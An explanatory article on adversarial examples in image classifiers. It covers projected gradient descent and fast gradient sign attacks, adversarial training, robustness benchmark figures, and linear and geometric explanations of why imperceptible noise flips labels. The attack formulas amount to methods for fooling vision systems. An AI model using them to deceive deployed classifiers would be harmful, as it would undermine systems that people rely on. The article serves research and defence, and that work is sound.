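# Why image classifiers are more sensitive to imperceptible noise than to semantically salient content

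## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by training on labelled pictures. They label most ordinary photographs correctly. Since 2013, however, researchers have known how to make them fail by shifting the pixels of a correctly labelled photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice. The network then gives the altered picture a wrong label, often with high confidence. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) calls the altered picture an adversarial example and the signal added to it an adversarial perturbation.

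A classifier can also keep its answer when an image has lost all its salient content, meaning the shape and parts by which people recognise the object. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network assigned more than 90% probability to a chosen class. With an ordinarily trained network, the finished pictures still looked like noise. The network therefore answers "cat" for both a photograph of a cat and a square of coloured static.

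Some researchers explain classifiers' sensitivity to imperceptible noise by the way many small effects add up, and others by the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Another explanation is that classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are faint patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse.

### The exact claim

The title's claim is about how strongly a classifier responds per unit of change in the image. Without that qualification the claim is false, because classifiers do respond to salient content. Replacing a cat with a truck nearly always changes the label, but it alters thousands of pixel values, many of them by a lot. An adversarial perturbation also changes the label, while altering the same values by very little.

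The claim also applies only to computed perturbations. Random noise of the same size usually does little, because its many small effects mostly cancel, while those of a computed perturbation add up. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) compared the two by running an attack several times on the same picture and drawing straight lines between the resulting perturbed versions. The network's error all along those lines was considerably higher than at a random point within the same allowed distance of the original.

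### Pictures as lists of numbers

An image file stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Researchers usually divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. Most experiments use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures. CIFAR-10 has ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) and pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, so each picture is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, in its most common version, has a thousand classes, and networks usually take its photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Each picture is a point in a space of 3,072 or 150,528 dimensions, and a perturbation is a short step away from that point.

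Many classifiers process this list by convolution. The network slides a small grid of weights, often 3 × 3, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds the products, so a suitable grid gives a large result at, say, a vertical edge. A layer applies many such grids and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The results then go to the next layer, which does the same. The last layer produces one number per class, called the score or logit. A fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the network picks the class with the highest probability.

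The loss measures a network's error during training. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The training algorithm calculates how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. Applying the same calculation to the pixels, with the weights held fixed, gives the input gradient, which is the rate at which the loss or a class score changes when each pixel value changes slightly. Attackers use the input gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel value. Several attribution methods, which try to divide credit for a decision among the inputs, also start from it.

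Researchers choose the maximum size of a perturbation by convention. They call this limit the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, and measure it in one of two ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. On CIFAR-10 the customary L-infinity budget is 8/255, so a red value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range, and all 3,072 values may change at once. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Spread evenly, that is a little over two brightness levels per value, but the attacker may instead change a single value by half its range.

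These steps are short compared with the distance between random pictures. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. Salvatore and colleagues give an expected squared distance of 512 between two pictures drawn at random from all possible 32 × 32 pictures, which is a distance of about 22.6, or thirteen times as far. Real photographs resemble each other more than random pictures do, so this is only a rough scale. The budget has to stay small for the test to be meaningful. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move every value by more than half the range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label.

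### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. It is called projected gradient descent, although it climbs the loss (equivalently, it descends the loss with its sign reversed). Starting from a random point within the budget around the original picture $x$, whose correct label is $y$, it repeats one update:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

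Here $L$ is the loss, $\nabla_x L$ its input gradient at the current picture and $\alpha$ the step size. In each round, the attack computes the input gradient and uses only its sign, moving each pixel value up by $\alpha$ if an increase would raise the loss and down by $\alpha$ otherwise. A projection then resets any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. For example, take a red value of 100, a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2. If the random start puts the value at 103 and the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection resets to 108. To obtain one particular wrong label, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

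On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 7 such steps when training and 20 when testing. To check how good the search is, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around the same picture. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, even though the end points lay far apart, so one picture has many different perturbations of about equal strength. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would find much stronger ones, but granted that isolated exceptions might exist.

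The attack needs full access to the network's weights. An attacker without that access can compute a perturbation on a different network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works against the target network.

### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence puts the attack inside the training procedure. Ordinary training chooses weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small on unmodified pictures. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst permitted version of each picture:

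$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, with $\delta$ as the perturbation, and the outer minimum is training. The procedure takes a batch of pictures, runs projected gradient descent on each against the current network, and updates the weights on the perturbed pictures with their original labels. It then repeats this with the next batch, attacking the updated network. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies the weight update when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neural networks meet neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that each training step takes about nine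 times the usual computation with a ten-step attack.

A robust classifier is one trained with this procedure, and a standard classifier is one trained only to label unmodified pictures. "Robust" is a relative term. The 2017 CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 87.3% of unmodified test pictures and 45.8% under the 20-step attack, while the same design with standard training reached 95.2% on unmodified pictures. Training on large one-step perturbations takes less computation, but the resulting networks withstood only those perturbations and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Very small networks trained against the full attack ended up giving every picture the same label.

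Perturbations transferred from other networks reduced the robust network's accuracy less than a direct attack did. Seven steps of projected gradient descent computed on the robust network itself cut its accuracy to 50.0%. Its accuracy was 64.2% under perturbations from a second, independently trained robust copy and 86.0% under those from a standard copy, only slightly below its accuracy on unmodified pictures.

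### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

A classifier is robust on a test picture if it labels the picture correctly and no perturbation within the budget changes that. There are too many perturbations to check them all. Even if each of the picture's 3,072 values can change only by a whole number of levels, up to 8 in either direction, there are 17 options per value and up to 17^3072 combinations. Evaluators instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the pictures that are still labelled correctly. A successful attack proves that the classifier isn't robust on that picture, but attacks can miss perturbations that would work. The reported robust accuracy is therefore at least as high as the true one, and stronger attacks may lower it.

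Evaluators now commonly use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, some of which use gradients while others only query the network. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard of the same name, reports that AutoAttack gave lower accuracy under attack than the original publications in almost every case that researchers re-examined. AutoAttack can also miss perturbations that fool a network. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, one defence's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when evaluators ran more attempts, and another's fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when they added perturbations transferred from the network it was based on. A third scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its design lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

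A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. One five-layer network on the leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so the true value lies between them. This certainty comes with low accuracy on unmodified pictures, of which the network labels only 44.73% correctly.

### How large the effect is today

The figures below come from the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026, for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. WideResNets are convolutional networks, and the two numbers in their names give their depth and width. XCiT is a transformer, a design explained below.

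| Classifier | Training | Correct, unmodified | Correct, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | standard | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10 (2017 method) | adversarial | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | adversarial | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| XCiT-L12 (2022) | adversarial | 91.73% | 57.58% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | adversarial | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The standard network's accuracy falls from nearly 95% to 0% under attack, and an earlier edition of RobustBench also lists it at 0% under the L2 budget of 0.5. The best entry, from Bartoldson and colleagues, used 300 million synthetic training images and almost matches the standard network on unmodified pictures, but the attack still changes its answers from right to wrong on a fifth of the test set. No later entry had overtaken it by April 2026. The task is harder with more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes,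 the best network on RobustBench scores 75.22% on unmodified pictures and 42.66% under attack. For ImageNet, where the usual budget is only 4/255, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under attack for a network with one billion weights trained on one billion images.

More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and projected that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors. Part of the remaining error came from the test itself. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. By the team's criterion, 727 of these no longer fitted their original label. For 39% of the 727, most of the human judges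 gave the same wrong answer as the network.

So a limit of 8/255 does not guarantee that people see the same content. The exact percentage is uncertain because it rests on three judges from the team that built the network, but some of the attacked pictures clearly show an object of the wrong class. The attack was aimed at a highly robust network, and in other experiments cited in the paper, perturbations computed against such networks fooled people more easily than those computed against standard ones. "Imperceptible" is therefore a fair description of the perturbations that defeat a standard classifier, but a less reliable one for those that defeat the best robust classifiers. Even so, removing the 727 doubtful pictures raises the network's score only to 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people.

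### Transformers and CLIP

Most of these figures are for convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into patches and, in each layer, mixes information between them using weights it computes from the picture. Researchers have debated whether this makes transformers more robust. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained both kinds of network adversarially and found that small choices mattered a great deal, especially replacing the layer that cuts the patches with a few convolutions. The transformer in the table still loses 34 percentage points under attack after adversarial training, so the design does not remove the vulnerability. The gap between it and the best convolutional network is weak evidence about architecture, because the two also differ in training data.

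CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, differs in its training objective too. It has no fixed list of classes. It learned from pictures paired with text to place both in a common space, and it classifies a picture by finding the closest description, such as "a photo of a cat". Earlier work had shown that adversarial perturbations fool it. Salvatore and colleagues found that a version of CLIP that uses a vision transformer to process pictures can also match what looks like noise to a description. Real photographs typically reach a similarity of about 0.3 with a short description of what they show. Starting from noise and following the gradient, they produced pictures that scored at least 0.6 with "a photo of a bedroom" and still looked like noise to people. The same procedure worked when the target text was a string of random letters.

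## 2013 to 2015: discovery and the explanation from linearity

Researchers had generally assumed that a network that labels a photograph correctly will also label slightly altered copies correctly, since a tiny change to the pixels does not change what the photograph shows. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that this assumption fails for deep networks. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network label a picture differently, and it was nearly always too small for people to see.

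### The first search

The attacks described above fix a budget and raise the loss as far as it will go. Szegedy and colleagues instead fixed the outcome and made the change as small as possible. For a picture $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, they wanted the shortest perturbation $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ answer $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

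The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within the valid range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised $c|r| + \mathrm{loss}(x+r,\,l)$. The first term grows with the size of the perturbation, and the second is large when the network does not assign the label $l$. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them. They ran L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that takes many gradient-based steps, and searched over values of $c$ to find a small perturbation that produced the label.

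They tested this on AlexNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet published the year before, and on a network of about a billion weights that had learned from ten million unlabeled YouTube images. It worked on every picture they tried. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For AlexNet, it averaged 0.0065 over 64 pictures, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness levels. AlexNet classified every altered picture in their published examples as "ostrich".

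Most of the measurements come from smaller classifiers for MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Some of these classifiers were linear, meaning that each class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training.

| MNIST classifier | Error, unmodified training pictures | Error, random noise of size 0.1 | Average distortion that makes every answer wrong |
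|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 10% | 10.1% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 21.2% | 18.3% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 0% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 0% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder layer plus linear classifier | 0.57% | 0.8% | 0.086 |

The random noise was at least as large as the computed perturbation in five of the six rows, yet it hardly affected the error. Even when noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, classifiers still labeled about half of them correctly. Very strong weight decay more than doubled the distortion an attacker needed, but the resulting classifier got a fifth of the ordinary digits wrong. The rows for linear classifiers mattered most for the explanation that followed.

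### Transfer to networks trained on other pictures

To test whether the perturbations depended on some accident of a single training run, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and one on the second, and gave each network the perturbed test images computed for the others.

The perturbations transferred weakly at their minimal size. Those computed for one network trained on the first half of the data caused 26.2% errors in the other network trained on that half, but only 5.9% in the network trained on the second half. Random noise of about the same size caused 2.6% and 2.4%. Enlarging the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1 raised the error rates to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused under 3%. A minimal perturbation stops just past the boundary of the network it was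 computed for, which probably explains why it often fails to fool another network. The direction of a perturbation transfers much better than its exact end point, even between networks that share no training images.

### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial inputs lie in "pockets" of extremely low probability. A test set would almost never contain such an input, but the pockets might be scattered so densely that every test picture has one nearby, much as every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

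In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) describe a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative. It is right on every irrational number and wrong on every rational one. A number drawn at random from the real line is irrational with probability one, so the classifier scores perfectly on any random test, even though there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every test point. The example proves that perfect test results are compatible with errors near every input, but it does not explain why training would produce such a classifier.

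Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could stretch a small change in its input. The limits range from 2.75 to 11 per layer, and their product is roughly 800,000. They noted that a small limit would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist. The statistician Cosma Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014. In his slides, later published as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, he objected that such a limit describes the greatest stretch anywhere in the input space, not the behaviour near a given photograph.

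### Parallel work on evading malware detectors

Security researchers developed gradient-based attacks independently. Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* in 2013 and posted it online in 2017. Their main target was a detector that counts keywords in PDF files to decide whether a file is malicious. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because removing them could corrupt the file. A linear detector almost always failed after five to ten additions. An attacker without access to the detector could train a copy on 100 files, attack the copy, and do nearly as well.

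They also made a linear classifier misclassify a handwritten 3 as a 7. The changes could total at most 5,000 grey levels across the image's 784 pixels, but they did not have to be invisible. The result was therefore evidence that an attacker can use gradients to fool a classifier, but not that imperceptible changes are enough to do so.

In the linear case, the best attack depends on how the perturbation is limited. The gradient of a weighted sum is the list of weights, whatever values the inputs take. If the total change is limited, the attacker does best by changing the input with the largest weight until it reaches its maximum, then moving to the next. An L-infinity limit restricts the change to each input separately but not the total, so the attacker does best by changing all the inputs at once.

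### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) based their explanation on this second case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They noted that linear classifiers also have adversarial examples. A linear classifier separates two classes with a single flat boundary, so it cannot have scattered pockets. Extreme nonlinearity therefore cannot be necessary for adversarial examples to exist.

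Take a score that is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights $w$, and add a perturbation $\eta$ that changes no input by more than $\epsilon$:

$$w^\top(x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top\eta$$

To make the last term as large as possible, the attacker raises each input by $\epsilon$ where its weight is positive and lowers it by $\epsilon$ where the weight is negative. In symbols, $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every input then contributes $\epsilon|w_i|$, and no contribution cancels another. If the weights have an average magnitude of $m$, the score moves by

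$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

The largest change to any one input stays at $\epsilon$ no matter how many inputs there are, but the shift in the score grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

For an ImageNet picture with $n = 150{,}528$ values and weights that all have magnitude 0.01, changing one value by $\epsilon = 8/255$, or about 0.0314, moves the score by only 0.000314, but together the changes move it by about 47. If the score is the difference between two class scores, this multiplies the odds between the classes by $e^{47}$, which is more than $10^{20}$.

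If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, the contributions keep their size, but about half are positive and half negative. The typical size of their sum then grows with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. Here it is $0.000314 \times 388$, or about 0.12, which changes the odds by about 13%. The aligned perturbation is therefore $\sqrt{n}$, or about 388, times as effective as a random one that changes each pixel value by just as much. Results on random noise from 2016 onwards extend this comparison to curved boundaries.

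### "Accidental steganography"

Goodfellow and colleagues described the effect as "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture or text. In their account, a linear model responds only to the signal that aligns with its weights, even if the picture contains other signals of far greater amplitude. This was an early explanation of why faint noise can outweigh visible content.

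Suppose that half of the 150,528 weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01, mixed in a fine random pattern. Brightening a uniform mid-grey picture by 0.3, a change that anyone would see, leaves the score unchanged because the positive and negative weights cancel. Painting a white square of 100 × 100 pixels on the original grey picture covers a fifth of it and raises 30,000 values by 0.5 each. The weights on those values also have randomly mixed signs, so the score typically moves by only about 0.9. An invisible pattern that matches the signs of the weights moves the score by 47.

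Such a classifier's response to a change depends on how well the change matches its weights, and a large, smooth, visible change can match them very poorly. However, the example assumes that the weights form a fine random pattern, and it doesn't show whether training produces weights of that kind.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same explanation to apply. Many use ReLUs, units that pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero, so the whole network computes a function made of linear pieces joined together. Training is easier when units behave almost linearly, so designers favor ReLUs and tune older, smoother units to stay mostly in their near-linear range.

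If the loss $J$ is roughly linear around a picture, then

$$J(x+\eta) \approx J(x) + \eta^\top \nabla_x J(x)$$

This is the same problem as before, with the input gradient in place of the weights, and it has the same solution:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big)$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient. It needs one gradient calculation per picture, whereas L-BFGS needs a long search. Projected gradient descent repeats a smaller version of the same step. For a linear classifier with two classes, a single step is exact, meaning that no other perturbation with the same limit per pixel increases the loss more. For a neural network, the method tests the hypothesis that the loss is nearly linear around the input, because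 if the loss curved strongly, the linear approximation would soon become inaccurate and the step would often fail.

| Classifier | Data | $\epsilon$ | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ten digits | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
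| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Each unit of a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums. An RBF network responds strongly only near stored reference points. The attack raised a linear classifier's error from 1.6% to 99% on the easier task of telling 3s from 7s.

These budgets are large. On MNIST, a step of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range and plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The CIFAR-10 budget was about a fifth of the typical spread of the preprocessed pixel values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also includes an ImageNet example that comes closer to imperceptible noise, though it is a single picture and not an error rate.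 GoogLeNet labels the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step with $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, it labels the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

### What the linear account explained

Near-linearity explains why one-step attacks succeed, and it also predicts that adversarial examples lie in broad regions. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST digit along the direction of the attack and tracked its class scores. The scores were nearly piecewise linear in $\epsilon$, the size of the perturbation. The classification stayed wrong over a wide range of $\epsilon$, whereas small, scattered pockets of adversarial examples would have made the label change repeatedly.

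Broad regions of error also make transfer less surprising, because a perturbation only has to point roughly the same way as the second network's gradient and be large enough. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that different networks often give the *same* wrong answer because they all resemble the linear classifier one would obtain from the same data. They attacked a maxout network and tested the resulting images on a linear classifier and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the linear classifier both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. The linear classifier's higher agreement fits their hypothesis, but it would also fit any other account in which classifiers learn similar things from similar data, such as the later explanation of transfer by shared features.

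The linear explanation also covers confident answers to meaningless pictures. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data in a direction that favours a class, even if the picture shows nothing recognisable. Given 10,000 pictures of random noise, a maxout network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit in 98.35% of cases, while the RBF network never did.

Training on randomly perturbed digits still left an error rate of 86% to 90% on adversarial examples. The linearity explanation predicts this failure, because the network learns little about the harmful direction from random noise. Training on fast gradient sign perturbations reduced the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%.

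### Objections and later tests

That last success also shows a limit of the explanation from linearity. Networks that withstand the one-step attack are still fooled by projected gradient descent within the same budget. The loss must therefore curve within that distance, because if it were linear, one step would find the worst perturbation, and a network that withstood it would withstand all the others. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), some adversarial examples violate local linearity, and less linear classifiers are no more robust.

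Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured this nonlinearity directly. For a ReLU network, they could calculate every point where a straight line between two images passes from one linear piece to the next. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the line from an image to the adversarial version made by the fast gradient sign method crossed many pieces. On MNIST, it typically crossed about 1.4 times as many per unit of length as a line in a random direction. The gradients along the line differed from the gradient at its start by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that these results falsified the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

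They did refute its literal form, in which a picture and its adversarial version lie on one flat piece. But the attack can work without this. The thousands of components of the gradient may change a great deal while their sum along the line of attack keeps raising the loss, and the high success rate of one-step attacks suggests that it usually does. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that the same change in the input crosses up to five times fewer pieces in adversarially trained networks. So Goodfellow and colleagues' summary that networks are "too linear" misidentifies the cause, which is a steep slope summed over many inputs. A linear score with a very small slope is safe.

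Theorists have since proved a version of the claim for networks with random weights, as networks have before training. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied inputs with $d$ values and length $\sqrt{d}$. The network's score and the length of its gradient are both typically around 1, so a step of length about 1 along the gradient is enough to reverse the score's sign if the gradient stays nearly constant over that distance. They proved that it does, because the curvature is only of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. The step is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ as long as the input, which for an ImageNet picture is one part in 388, ignoring constants. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the restriction on the network's width, allowed a much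 broader class of units, and needed near-linearity only along the gradient.

These proofs show that the vulnerability can arise without overfitting or flawed data. But a random network has learned nothing, and one might expect a trained network to respond much more strongly to a real digit or animal than to a random direction.

Tanay and Griffin argued in 2016 that the shift $\epsilon m n$ grows with $n$, but so does the score of the unperturbed picture, so the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, over 50 times as many inputs, and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and for both, an attacker had to change the pixels by about 0.16 of the brightness range to make 99% of the answers wrong.

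Whether the ratio stays constant depends on how well ordinary pictures match the weights. In the worked example, a picture whose values all lie 0.5 above or below mid-grey typically scores about 2 if its pattern is unrelated to the weights, so an adversarial shift of 47 is far larger than the score. If the pattern matches the weights exactly, the score is about 750 and the same shift is small by comparison. Enlarging a digit preserves its match with the weights, which is why the enlarged digits were no easier to attack. High dimension makes a classifier vulnerable only if real pictures produce small scores compared with the score of a perfectly matched pattern.

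Some linear classifiers meet the safe condition. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of 100 × 100 pictures in which the left half is random noise and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 pictures from each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker can change its answer only by pushing the right half past mid-grey, which would change people's answer too. When a linear classifier is trained to separate real images of 3s and 7s, its weights resemble an average 3 minus an average 7. The perturbations that fool it are visible and partly interpretable, while those that fool deep networks on ImageNet are neither visible nor interpretable.

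Linearity therefore explains how a steep slope turns many tiny changes into a large one, but not why training on photographs produces the steep slope. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that ordinary training does not require resistance to perturbations, and Shalizi similarly noted that it leaves the network unconstrained in large gaps around every training picture. Both observations explain why training permits a steep slope. Tanay and Griffin proposed a more specific cause, that the class boundary tilts until it lies close to the data. Montanari and Wu point out that near-linearity is also compatible with another cause, that the network's weights follow faint patterns that actually predict the label.

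## From 2016: explanations from high-dimensional geometry

A classifier's decision boundary between two classes is the set of images that it scores equally for both. The smallest adversarial perturbation, measured by Euclidean length, is the straight step from an image to the nearest boundary. The early findings seem contradictory because almost every photograph lies very close to a boundary, yet random noise many times longer than that distance rarely moves the photograph across it.

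### Random noise and worst-case noise

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, explained how a classifier can withstand random noise yet be fooled by a much smaller perturbation aimed at its decision boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and an image lies at distance $r$ from it. A step straight towards the boundary needs length $r$ to reach it. In a random direction, only the component perpendicular to the boundary matters, and in $d$ dimensions that component is typically $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the step's length. Random noise therefore has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long to reach the boundary. For ImageNet images this factor is nearly 400, the same as the ratio between the effects of aligned and random changes on a linear score.

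Fawzi and colleagues extended the result to curved boundaries. They measured curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary without crossing it, so a smaller ball means a sharper bend. If the bend is gentle enough relative to $r$, the factor stays close to $\sqrt{d}$. They also considered an attacker with partial control, who receives $m$ random directions and picks the worst perturbation that combines them. Its length is about

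$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; r$$

With $m$ at 1% of $d$, the attacker needs only ten times the minimum length, which may still be invisible.

For four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the average over 1,000 pictures stayed within 10% of this formula's prediction for values of $m$ from 1% to 100% of $d$. In one demonstration, the perturbation consisted entirely of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The network labelled the result "pineapple", although it looked just like the original. An attacker thus has many directions to choose from. The evidence for gentle curvature is weaker, because Fawzi and colleagues inspected only two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat.

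The formula takes $r$ as given. It explains why random noise fails to reveal a nearby boundary, but not why the boundary is nearby.

### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

Photographs lie near a surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space of possible pictures. They vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tanay and Griffin proposed that classifiers are sensitive to imperceptible noise because a decision boundary can separate the photographs correctly where it crosses this surface and still run close beside it elsewhere.

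A case with two directions shows how. Let the data have a variance of 1 along the first direction and one millionth along the second, and start with a boundary at right angles to the first. Tilting the boundary by an angle $\theta$ changes the label of only a small share of normally distributed data:

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\big(\sqrt{10^{-6}}\,\tan\theta\big)$$

At a tilt of 89 degrees, the share is 1.8%. A picture that was one unit from the upright boundary is now $\cos 89°$, or about 0.017 units, from the tilted one, so its distance has fallen by a factor of 57 with almost no effect on accuracy. If the data do not vary at all along the second direction, no label changes, whatever the tilt. The shortest perturbation that changes the classifier's label now points almost entirely along the second direction. Photographs hardly differ in that direction, so the perturbation does not resemble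 anything people would use to tell the classes apart.

Tanay and Griffin proved this for linear classifiers. In their experiments, whether training produced such a tilt depended on regularisation, the penalty on large weights. With a heavy penalty, the classifier approached choosing the class whose average image was nearest, while with a light one it tilted along low-variance directions to fit chance patterns in the training set. They concluded that the strongest adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting.

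Overfitting is unlikely to be the whole cause in deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues had found that perturbations transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, and a perturbation that exploits only the accidents of one half should not fool a network trained on the other. In Tanay and Griffin's own analysis, a boundary can also tilt along a low-variance direction that helps to predict the label, which increases accuracy but reduces robustness.

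*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the boundary's tilt. The loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so without the tilt, perturbations that follow the gradient should stay close to the data manifold. That would explain why adversarial examples computed on robust networks lie closer to real images.

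### Two spheres

Another group of explanations does not depend on the decision boundary being badly placed. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) argued that in many dimensions even a very low error rate can put an error close to almost every input. They tested this on an artificial task in which the classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a 500-dimensional point lies on. Their attack follows the gradient but rescales the point to its original radius after every step, so the point stays on the data manifold and the correct answer never changes.

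They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. The attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

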